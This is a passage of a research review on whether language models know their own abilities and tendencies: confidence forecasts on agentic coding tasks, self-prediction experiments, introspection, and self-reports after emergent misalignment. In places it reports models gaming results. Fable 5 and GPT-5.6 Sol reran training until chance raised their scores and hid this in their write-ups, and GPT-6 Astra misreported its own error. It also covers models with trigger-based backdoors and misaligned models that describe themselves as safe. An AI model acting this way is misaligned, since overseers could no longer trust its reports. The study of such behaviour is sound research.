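Their decisions were nonetheless consistent with their forecasts. At each level of earnings $w$, most decisions fitted a threshold $p_T$, above which the model accepted. A rational decision-maker is indifferent at the threshold, so its utility $u$ satisfies

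$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

If a model with no earnings yet has a confidence threshold of 0.7 for accepting contracts, it weighs losing a dollar about 2.3 times as heavily as gaining one. All the models were cautious in this way, so a small drop in confidence could sharply reduce the number of contracts they accepted. Barkan and colleagues take the consistency between the models' stated confidence and their decisions as a sign that stated confidence reflects what guides their choices. But each model wrote its forecast and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen the decision to match the forecast.

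The experiment also provides little evidence about whether models know their own particular abilities. To give every model the same odds, the researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They adjusted the pools for two models released later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A good judge of difficulty could therefore have made the right decision on every contract without knowing which model would do the work.

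### Forecasts that change during the work

An agent partway through a task knows more than it did at the start, so its forecasts of success should improve. Barkan and colleagues tested this with five OpenAI models and five Claude models, including two reasoning models in each group. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must resolve a reported issue in a real software project. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls and estimated its chance of success after every call.

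All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. In the Sonnet models, AUROC rose early on and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first separated those tasks from the rest, but it kept rising slowly on the others until much of the difference was gone. Several Sonnet models improved again when asked to reflect on the finished work. In the OpenAI models, AUROC generally rose with each step, except in GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned on. Overall, the reasoning models forecast no better than the others, although the researchers had expected them to.

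*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and newer models. One copy of a model attempted each of 100 tasks, and another copy estimated the first copy's chance of success. Before the attempt, the second copy could read the project's files but not run any code. During the attempt it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the proposed code change. The table shows the average estimate, with AUROC in parentheses.

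| Estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| One quarter through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Three quarters through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

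Gemini is the most extreme case. Before the attempts, it predicted success on almost every task. After an ordinary review of the work, it estimated the chance of success at 77 percent on average, but the actual success rate was 22 percent.

For all three models, AUROC was higher before the attempt than after an ordinary review, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. On one task, a copy estimated a 45 percent chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a browser setting. After the attempt, a reviewer found the logic sound and estimated 82 percent, but the solution had failed. However, the differences in AUROC aren't statistically significant for any of the models, with only 100 tasks tested.

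Confidence fell during the work, whereas it rose for the Sonnet models in the earlier study. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy and told it to consider signs of confusion. Either difference could have reversed the trend.

Claude's growing doubt mostly didn't help separate the tasks it would solve from those it would fail. Its average estimate fell from 58 to 17 percent between the first and third quarter marks, which improved its ECE from 0.31 to 0.21, but its AUROC got worse. Its confidence dropped slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve. Calibration improved because Claude's estimates moved towards the success rate, whereas a constant forecaster's calibration improves when the success rate moves towards its guess.

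### Asking for bugs instead of approval

The last row of the table comes from a reviewer that had to search for bugs before estimating the chance of success. Searching for bugs first lowered overconfidence and ECE in all three models. In one case, a one-line addition meant to make a book identifier available failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85 percent chance of success, while a reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25 percent after finding that a later function would still leave the identifier out.

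Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the bug search helped the reviewer distinguish working solutions from failed ones or only lowered its estimates overall. In GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by about 11 points for working solutions and 12 for failed ones, so the search had only lowered them overall. Rescaling the ordinary reviewer's estimates with a fitted curve reduced its ECE to 0.01, far better than the 0.30 from the bug search. In the other two models, confidence fell more for failed solutions than for working ones, by 18 points compared with 5 in Gemini and 16 compared with 8 in Claude. This looks like a real gain in discrimination, although again the sample was too small to be sure. The bug search also cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for the ordinary review.

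The researchers considered whether models were overconfident because they favored their own work. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's solutions higher than its own, by 19 points. GPT succeeded more often in the main experiment, so both models may have rated its solutions higher because they were better. Both models were also overconfident about each other's work.

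### Ratings of effort and ability

Models may give more useful information when asked about something other than their confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task, from coding and math to translation and moral judgment. After each answer, the model rated its confidence on a scale of 1 to 10, along with the effort the task had taken, its understanding and its ability. It also gave three emotional ratings, such as how pleasant the task was.

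For most models, ratings of effort or ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did, with higher effort ratings indicating that a wrong answer was more likely. On standard tasks, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 AUROC points in commercial models and 8.4 in open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each model's best rating after seeing the results. But effort also improved predictions when they added it to confidence in a statistical model, which doesn't depend on that selection. The emotional ratings added very little.

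Effort ratings were most useful on tasks that required reasoning, whereas confidence and ability ratings did better on factual recall. This makes sense, since a model can recall a wrong name with as little effort as a right one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort was better calibrated than confidence, but an effort rating of 7 isn't a probability, so this result depends on how they converted the ratings into probabilities.

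Some evidence suggests that the ratings carry information about the particular model. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings kept most of their predictive value after the researchers controlled for an outside estimate of difficulty.

The models gave all of these ratings after answering. In a further experiment on the hard tasks, the models considered one or more of the ratings first and could then decline to answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, counting only the questions each model answered.

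| What the model considered | GPT-5.2 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, had to answer | 38.5 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| Nothing, could decline | 44.8 | 32.2 | 44.4 | 52.5 |
| Confidence | 45.6 | 35.2 | 45.7 | 52.8 |
| Effort | 45.7 | 39.4 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Confidence, effort and ability | 45.8 | 41.5 | 53.4 | 53.2 |

Considering more than confidence clearly helped Claude and DeepSeek but barely helped GPT. Gemini's effort and ability ratings before answering were more informative than its confidence. But like GPT-4.1 with its contracts, Gemini didn't act on this information, and it hardly ever declined a question it would have got wrong.

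### Which tasks and which attempts

A forecast can correctly identify the tasks that a model usually fails, or the attempts that will fail at a task the model sometimes completes. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) distinguished between the two while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent to state its confidence at every step, with a reward based on whether the whole attempt succeeded.

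The first round of training, on recorded attempts, raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence from 0.517 to 0.681 in a simulated household, from 0.578 to 0.722 in text games and from 0.462 to 0.850 in an online shop. But a predictor that used only step number and output length reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799. An agent that is still working after many steps is probably stuck, so the step number can predict failure fairly well. After Hathidara removed the effects of step number and length, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, compared with roughly chance before training.

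Some OpenAI models' forecasts improved as they worked. But Barkan and colleagues told each agent how many tool calls it had used before asking for an estimate, so some of the improvement may come from agents becoming less confident on tasks that were taking a long time.

When Hathidara trained the agent on its own live attempts in the household, the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the agent could recognize which tasks it would tend to fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Every attempt at a task looks the same before the agent acts, so a forecast made in advance gives little information about a single attempt.

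An agent's early doubts may also concern a plan that it later drops. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested standard measures of uncertainty on long research tasks, where agents often abandon one line of search for another, and concluded that early uncertainty can't predict failure. The model's activations may contain information about success that these measures miss. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used the activations of three small models to predict whether agents would eventually succeed at command-line, database and Python tasks. Its predictions were better than those of methods based on the models' output.

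### How newer models judge their finished work

For the strongest models of late 2026, the closest evidence comes from tests of their work rather than their forecasts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six of these models tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. Very capable models may also judge their own work poorly. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work than less advanced ones, and sometimes more biased.

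*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment, from an earlier round of Epoch's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra missed its own mistake. Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. Astra presented this as a key finding about those models' abilities.

A model can also overstate its success when it has evidence to the contrary. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper. Sol achieved at most 15 percent of that method's gains in comparable training time, and Fable's technique didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then reported the inflated results. Their transcripts show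 that both recognized that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out.

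## Predicting its own outputs

To predict whether it will succeed at a task, a model has to judge both what it will do and whether that will be good enough. Researchers can remove the second requirement by asking the model only what it would output. They can then check the prediction without an answer key by giving the model the prompt and comparing its reply with what it predicted.

### Asking about an answer the model hasn't given

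The best-known test of this kind, by Binder and colleagues, asked a model to predict a property of its own reply. For example, if the model continued the sequence "France, Japan, Portugal" with "China", the right prediction of the second character was "h". The model made its prediction in a separate conversation, without writing out any reasoning. Other questions asked for the first, second or third word of the reply, whether it would start with a vowel, whether a number would be even, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options.

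Before fine-tuning, most models did no better than a baseline that always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time, barely above that baseline. But models that hadn't been trained on the task refused about half of the questions about hypothetical replies, and Binder and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. Refusals therefore account for part of the low scores, and part of the improvement after fine-tuning comes from models learning to answer at all.

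The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of correct predictions about itself. The examples came from six datasets: sentences from Wikipedia, sequences of countries, sequences of colors, science exam questions, and two sets of choices about wealth and power. They tested the models on six other datasets: story sentences, sequences of animals, sequences of English words, questions from the MMLU exam, and choices about short-term reward and survival. The models predicted the same properties in training and testing. For example, a model had practiced naming the second character of its output, but never when the output was an animal. GPT-4o's accuracy on the held-out datasets rose to 49.4 percent.

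### Two models trained on the same facts

To test for privileged access, Binder and colleagues compared each model with a second model trained on the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's replies, predicted them with only 31.8 percent. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted its own replies with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted them with 36.6 percent. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

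More training data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples.

The models also got better at estimating how likely their replies were, although training used only each model's most likely reply, with no information about its probability. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. A calibrated prediction of the second character would give "a" a probability of 70 percent. On questions like this, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points after it trained on its own replies. Training GPT-4o on Llama's replies reduced the gap only to 21.3. For Llama, however, this advantage was clear only for first words and second characters, not for ethical choices or exam options.

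### Changing the behavior afterwards

If a fine-tuned model had memorized a description of itself, the description would go out of date when its behavior changed. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how the model replied to other prompts, but the new training included no questions about the model's own replies. On held-out prompts where its reply had changed, its predictions matched the new reply 35.4 percent of the time and the old one 21.7 percent.

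The predictions had therefore mostly changed with the behavior, though their accuracy was well below the earlier 49.4 percent. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. The new training was also limited to relatively few examples, because models lost the ability to predict themselves when trained on many more. Predictions of how often a model does something across many prompts seem to adapt less well. *Strangers to Themselves* found that a model fine-tuned on a record of its own behavior partly describes how it behaved before the fine-tuning.

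### Where self-prediction fails

The method worked only for short replies. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a reply, or whether their film review would be positive. They also failed to predict whether their answer to a question would be correct, although models that Kadavath and colleagues trained with a different method had learned to do this.

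Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", with 74.5 percent accuracy against a baseline of 50 percent. It had no advantage over another model, since GPT-4o predicted Llama's response with 76.5 percent accuracy.

Training on self-prediction didn't give GPT-4o broader self-knowledge. On a benchmark of situational awareness, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, it scored 0.48 overall, compared with 0.49 for a version trained on similar tasks without self-prediction. It improved only on the token-prediction part of the benchmark, from 0.26 to 0.41.

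Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used probes on a model's activations from the prompt to predict whether it would later decline to answer, break a required format or give a low-confidence answer. Despite the paper's title, the probes made these predictions, not the models. The probes did better on larger models, but they too did worse on longer outputs.

### What could explain the advantage

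Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with earlier layers computing the reply the model would give and later layers extracting its second character. This would explain the failures on stories and reviews, because the tenth sentence of a story depends on nine that the model hasn't written.

Self-simulation could produce the whole advantage even if the model has no separate knowledge of itself. Suppose that each model works out its own reply and extracts the requested property correctly with probability $r$. Another model's reply has the same property on a share $s$ of prompts. Ignoring lucky guesses, a model predicts itself with accuracy $r$ and the other model predicts it with accuracy $rs$, so the advantage is

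$$r - rs = r(1-s).$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $s = 0.7$, the accuracies are 50 and 35 percent, close to the real results. Fine-tuning on the first model's replies could teach the other model to allow for the differences between them, but only where those differences follow a pattern that can be learned from the examples.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The other model is a weaker imitator | A stronger model should predict both itself and the weaker one better, or more examples should close the gap |
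| Each model simulates its own reply | The advantage should be limited to short replies, follow changes in behavior, and shrink as the two models become more alike |
| The model represents its own states or tendencies separately | The advantage should remain even over a nearly identical model, and could extend to long replies |

Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama each predicted its own outputs better than the other model could. These results count against weaker imitation and fit self-simulation well, but they can't rule out a separate representation, because the two models in each pair were quite different.

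Whether self-simulation counts as privileged access depends on the definition. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that it does, because the prediction uses internal states that an outsider lacks. They argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". A model that judges whether a review is positive also reads its own activations, but people don't usually call that introspection. By this standard, a model that works out "China" and reads off the second letter, "h", has only used its internal states, without representing them as its own.

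### Comparing nearly identical models

If a model's advantage in predicting itself comes only from similarity, a close relative should predict it almost as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. The models included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting weights, as well as base models and the assistants made from them.

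They used pairs of sentences, $S_1$ and $S_2$, that were nearly the same except that one was grammatical and the other wasn't. They measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

A second measure, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, comes from asking the model which sentence is better and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ should match its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ more closely than it matches the $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ of a nearly identical model.

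On 294 pairs that models disagreed about, the correlation between models' answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. But after the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. They found the same when they asked models which of two words better continued a text, including texts made of random words, where no answer was correct. Restricting the analysis to the largest models didn't change the result.

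This conflicts less with Binder and colleagues' results than it may seem to, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-prediction before fine-tuning. The studies also asked their models different questions. When asked which sentence is better English, a model may sensibly answer about grammar rather than report its own probabilities. Song and colleagues' main contribution is the comparison with near-twins, which the fine-tuning experiments lack. A more decisive test would fine-tune two OLMo models with different starting weights to predict each other's replies as well as their own.

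*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reconciles the two studies by accepting that a model predicts itself better than other models do, because it has access to its own learned abstractions. It adds that this advantage doesn't show that the model is explicitly aware of how it processes information.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Other researchers have looked for the advantage in a more practical task, predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) included this task in a benchmark of 18 models. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a grade-school math problem. Both predicted that adding a short misleading statement wouldn't change their answer, but when the researchers added it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and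 Gemini did so in all ten.

Reinforcement learning on questions about their own behavior improved the models' overall scores, but mostly didn't make them better than other models at predicting themselves. A Qwen model could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could, even when both had trained on the task. In one pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the models had an advantage in predicting how often a change would alter their own answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own and each other's behavior, and found that each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

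Some evidence also supports privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behavior helped outsiders predict that behavior better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. The advantage appeared even in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, though some of the other models might have benefited from seeing their own reasoning. However, the competing explanations came from other model families, so similarity could again explain the advantage.

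### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) does report an advantage without fine-tuning. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. A model must predict one of the first ten words of its reply, predict which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning, identify which of five similar questions produced a reply, or recover a secret word from clues written by another copy of the model. Across the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The researchers didn't control for similarity, so the advantage is consistent with self-simulation.

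For the dilemmas, they let a model reason ten times and recorded how often it chose each side, giving a distribution $p$. They compared this with the model's predictions, $p'$, and with its choices when it had to answer immediately, $p^*$. The distance between two distributions was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

GPT-5.2's predictions of its own choices were much closer to the choices it made after reasoning than the choices it made immediately were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behavior before it reasons.

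But this measure heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. If a model chooses side A in 70 percent of its reasoned answers and 99 percent of its immediate answers, the distance is 0.78. A prediction of 50 percent for each side has a distance of only 0.08, although it doesn't identify the side that the model favors. GPT-5.2's predictions could therefore look better just because they were less extreme.

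Another possibility, suggested by the researchers' analysis of Qwen3-32B, is that asking for a prediction simply improves the model's immediate judgment, bringing it closer to the reasoned one. Asking for a prediction made one late layer spread its attention over more of the prompt, and copying this attention pattern into the immediate answers reproduced 23.9 percent of the resulting shift between the two sides. This explanation depends on the researchers' conjecture that wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma.

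Naphade and colleagues tested whether ordinary supervised fine-tuning can teach self-prediction as a side effect. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 everyday questions to use arbitrary labels, drawn from a set of 50, as the first or second word of its replies, but never trained it to answer questions about itself. Afterwards, the model could name the right labels when asked what its first or second word would be.

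The researchers suggest that this explains how current models come to predict themselves. A simpler explanation is that the model ignored the request for a prediction and began its reply with the label, as it had learned to do. Binder and colleagues avoided this shortcut by asking for a property of the reply. The model's answers about the second word are harder to explain by this shortcut, because it had to start with a word that normally came later. But the experiment allowed only the 50 labels as output, so it doesn't show that the model would have named one without that restriction.

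### Anticipating an answer in order to avoid it

A model might use knowledge of its next answer without being able to describe it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested this with the Second Chance Game. A model first answers a multiple-choice question. In a new conversation, it sees the question again without its first answer, is told that answer was wrong, and must choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered the first time.

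Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is worded differently. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version, which told the model that its response had been lost and asked it to choose again. If $c_n$ is the share of answers that change in the neutral version and $c_g$ the share that change in the game, the score is

$$\frac{c_g - c_n}{1 - c_n},$$

which is 1 if the model always avoids its earlier answer and 0 if being told it was wrong makes no difference.

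Many models scored above zero, and newer and larger ones tended to do better. Ackerman then checked whether they could have succeeded by choosing randomly, picking an implausible option or making their answers more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both the science and factual questions. When these models changed an answer, they tended to switch to the option they had originally ranked second. In Ackerman's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, GPT-4o did this on 73 percent of the factual questions where it switched, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

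Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have, and were more likely to change them when they had been unsure. A model could also get this result by reasoning about the question rather than about itself. If the previous answer was wrong, then the most obvious option is probably wrong, and the next most plausible one is a good choice regardless of who answered first. Telling the model that another person had answered incorrectly would help distinguish these explanations.

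Predicting an answer also seems to be a different ability from judging confidence. Ackerman gave the same models another game, in which they could pass difficult questions to a teammate, and the models that did well were not the ones that had done well at predicting their answers.

### Model size and training stage

Larger models don't consistently predict themselves better. Binder and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was much worse at predicting itself than GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 70B, and they attribute this to its weaker general abilities. But on Introspect-Bench's word-prediction task, Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 60.4 percent, and the 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4 scored lowest, at 38.2 percent. Zeng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved self-prediction in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, so even fairly small models can learn some self-prediction.

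The training method affects how well the skill generalizes to new types of question. When Zeng and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning on the same data, the models did badly on types of question they hadn't trained on. Ackerman suspects that post-training also explains why OpenAI's models did best in the Second Chance Game, but those models differ from other companies' models in many other ways.

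No published study appears to have run Binder and colleagues' test across pretraining checkpoints. The closest studies use different tests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests OLMo after each training stage on whether it detects changes to its activations. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests fine-tuning checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on how accurately they report their preferences.

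Early checkpoints can't follow a question about a hypothetical reply, so researchers would probably have to fine-tune each one first. The results would then show when a model becomes able to learn self-prediction, rather than when it starts doing it without fine-tuning. Neighboring checkpoints would also give researchers nearly identical models to compare, which earlier fine-tuning experiments lacked. If models predict their outputs by simulating themselves, self-prediction should appear at about the same time as the ability to do other two-step tasks without writing out the intermediate step, such as giving the second letter of the capital of France.

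## Describing its own behavioral tendencies

A model that can predict a single reply may still be unable to describe its tendencies, such as how often it switches to a wrong answer when a user insists on it. To check a model's description of a tendency, researchers need to know how the model behaves, and the simplest way is to train the behavior into it.

### Tendencies that researchers put there

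In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. One set of examples always showed the model taking the riskier of two options, but never labeled the options as risky or safe. When the researchers asked such a model to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* recounts. A model trained on code with security flaws could state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. A third model learned to play a game called Make Me Say, in which it steered a conversation so that the other player said a secret word.

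Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran all three settings on Gemma and Qwen models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted how often the answers reflected the trained behavior. They also tested how small a change to the network would be enough. Their smallest adapter changed one layer, whose output for an input $x$ became

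$$h = Wx + \alpha\,(a^\top x)\,b,$$

where $W$ holds the original weights, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $a$ and $b$ are vectors learned in training. Since $a^\top x$ is a single number, the adapter can push the output only along the direction $b$.

| Trained behavior | Large adapter, all layers | Smallest adapter, best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% |
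| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% |

A single fixed vector, added to the activations without any adapter, did about as well as the small adapter. Each vector was specific to its behavior. When the researchers added the risk vector and asked about code, or added the code vector and asked about risk, only 10 to 22 percent of answers fitted.

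Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, suggest why so little is needed. In Gemma 3 12B, an adapter trained on risky or safe choices added nearly the same vector to the activations whatever the text, even for an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In a model trained to choose safely, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". They hypothesize that the model already has a general concept of risk or caution, which many parts of the network use. In their account, fine-tuning pushes the activations towards that concept, which changes both the model's choices and its answers about itself.

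*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that models need privileged access to their own internals to describe a trained tendency. The constant push suggests a less impressive explanation. When Bozoukov and colleagues asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", a model pushed towards risk might have answered "risk" because that is another risky choice, without reporting anything about its earlier ones.

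Conditional behavior is harder for models to describe. Wang and colleagues trained models to make risky choices when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. The models learned this almost perfectly, but they were worse than the original model at reporting that they had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had gotten better results on the same task, so the failure may depend on the model.

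### Reporting random preferences

Models can also report tendencies too detailed for a push towards one familiar concept to explain easily. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned to weigh the attributes of two options in a particular way. The researchers estimated the weights behind a model's choices with logistic regression, which assumes that

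$$\Pr(\text{choose A}) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\,(A_k - B_k)\Bigr),$$

where $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the two options' values on attribute $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The target weights were random. After fine-tuning, the weights behind the models' choices correlated with the targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model.

The weights the models reported also correlated with the weights they used, although the models never saw their own choices when reporting. The original models' reports correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just guessing what a sensible person would care about. Further training on accurate reports made the models' reports more accurate.

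A model's ability to describe its own behavioral tendencies may depend on its size and develop later than the tendencies themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* trained Qwen3 models to have randomly generated preferences for 100 characters. Before this training, all but the smallest models described their choices better than chance, probably because both the choices and the descriptions followed common sense. After training, only the 32-billion-parameter model showed signs of accurately reporting the random preferences.

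Between an earlier and a later checkpoint of that model's fine-tuning, performance on the choices rose modestly to 0.92, while the faithfulness of its reports rose sharply to 0.83, even though the model wasn't trained on self-reports. When the researchers disabled the trained adapter one layer at a time, the later checkpoint was affected five or six layers earlier in the network than the first one. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only once training has moved the representation of that preference to a suitable place in the network.

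### Through misalignment and back

Some fine-tuning changes a model much more than the researchers intended. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, becomes harmful on unrelated subjects too. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves change when they become misaligned and again when they are realigned.

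They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then realigned each model by training it on correct answers or secure code. At every stage they measured harmfulness, intentions and self-assessment, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For harmfulness, a judge model rated the worst of ten responses to each of 320 provocative prompts. For intentions, the models chose between harmful and harmless options in hypothetical situations. For self-assessment, the models judged themselves on questions such as whether they were good or evil. They did this by picking a label, giving a rating or a number, or answering an unrelated question in whichever of two languages stood for the label that fit them.

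| Training | Harmfulness | Stated intentions | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The original models averaged about 0.07. Across all 15 model versions, self-assessment and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-reports can be useful signals of a model's safety.

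The realigned trivia models are a serious exception. Their self-assessment returned almost to normal while their harmfulness stayed at 0.43. The smaller models accounted for this gap, since the full model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. Anyone relying on the smaller models' self-reports would have wrongly concluded that the realignment had worked.

The kind of training could explain this gap. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly should also answer "Are you harmless or harmful?" wrongly, and for the original GPT-4.1 the wrong answer is "harmful". Training on correct trivia would reverse that answer whether or not the model's conduct had improved. This can't be the whole explanation, because the code models' self-assessment rose even though they never trained on wrong answers to questions. But their results were weaker and less consistent.

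### Harmful models that call themselves safe

The correspondence can fail even before realignment. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They also showed each model one of its own responses beside an invented one of opposite harmfulness and asked which it would be more likely to write.

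| Training data | Prompts with a harmful response in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The financial, sports and medical models recognized 88 to 99 percent of their own very harmful responses, but did no better than chance on their harmless ones. The insecure-code model recognized 97 percent of its harmless responses but only 14 percent of its very harmful ones. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

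Weckauff and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice can make a model play a malicious character. Such a character would call itself malicious, so the model could describe itself accurately without examining its own behavior. In the other models, harmful behavior spread to new subjects, but the character's self-description mostly didn't spread with it. A preliminary analysis of the activations fits this account, because the direction that tracked harmful behavior was nearly perpendicular to the one that tracked self-assessment. The researchers don't know which property of the data decides the outcome. The difference between code and advice alone doesn't explain it, since the legal and security models were also trained on advice.

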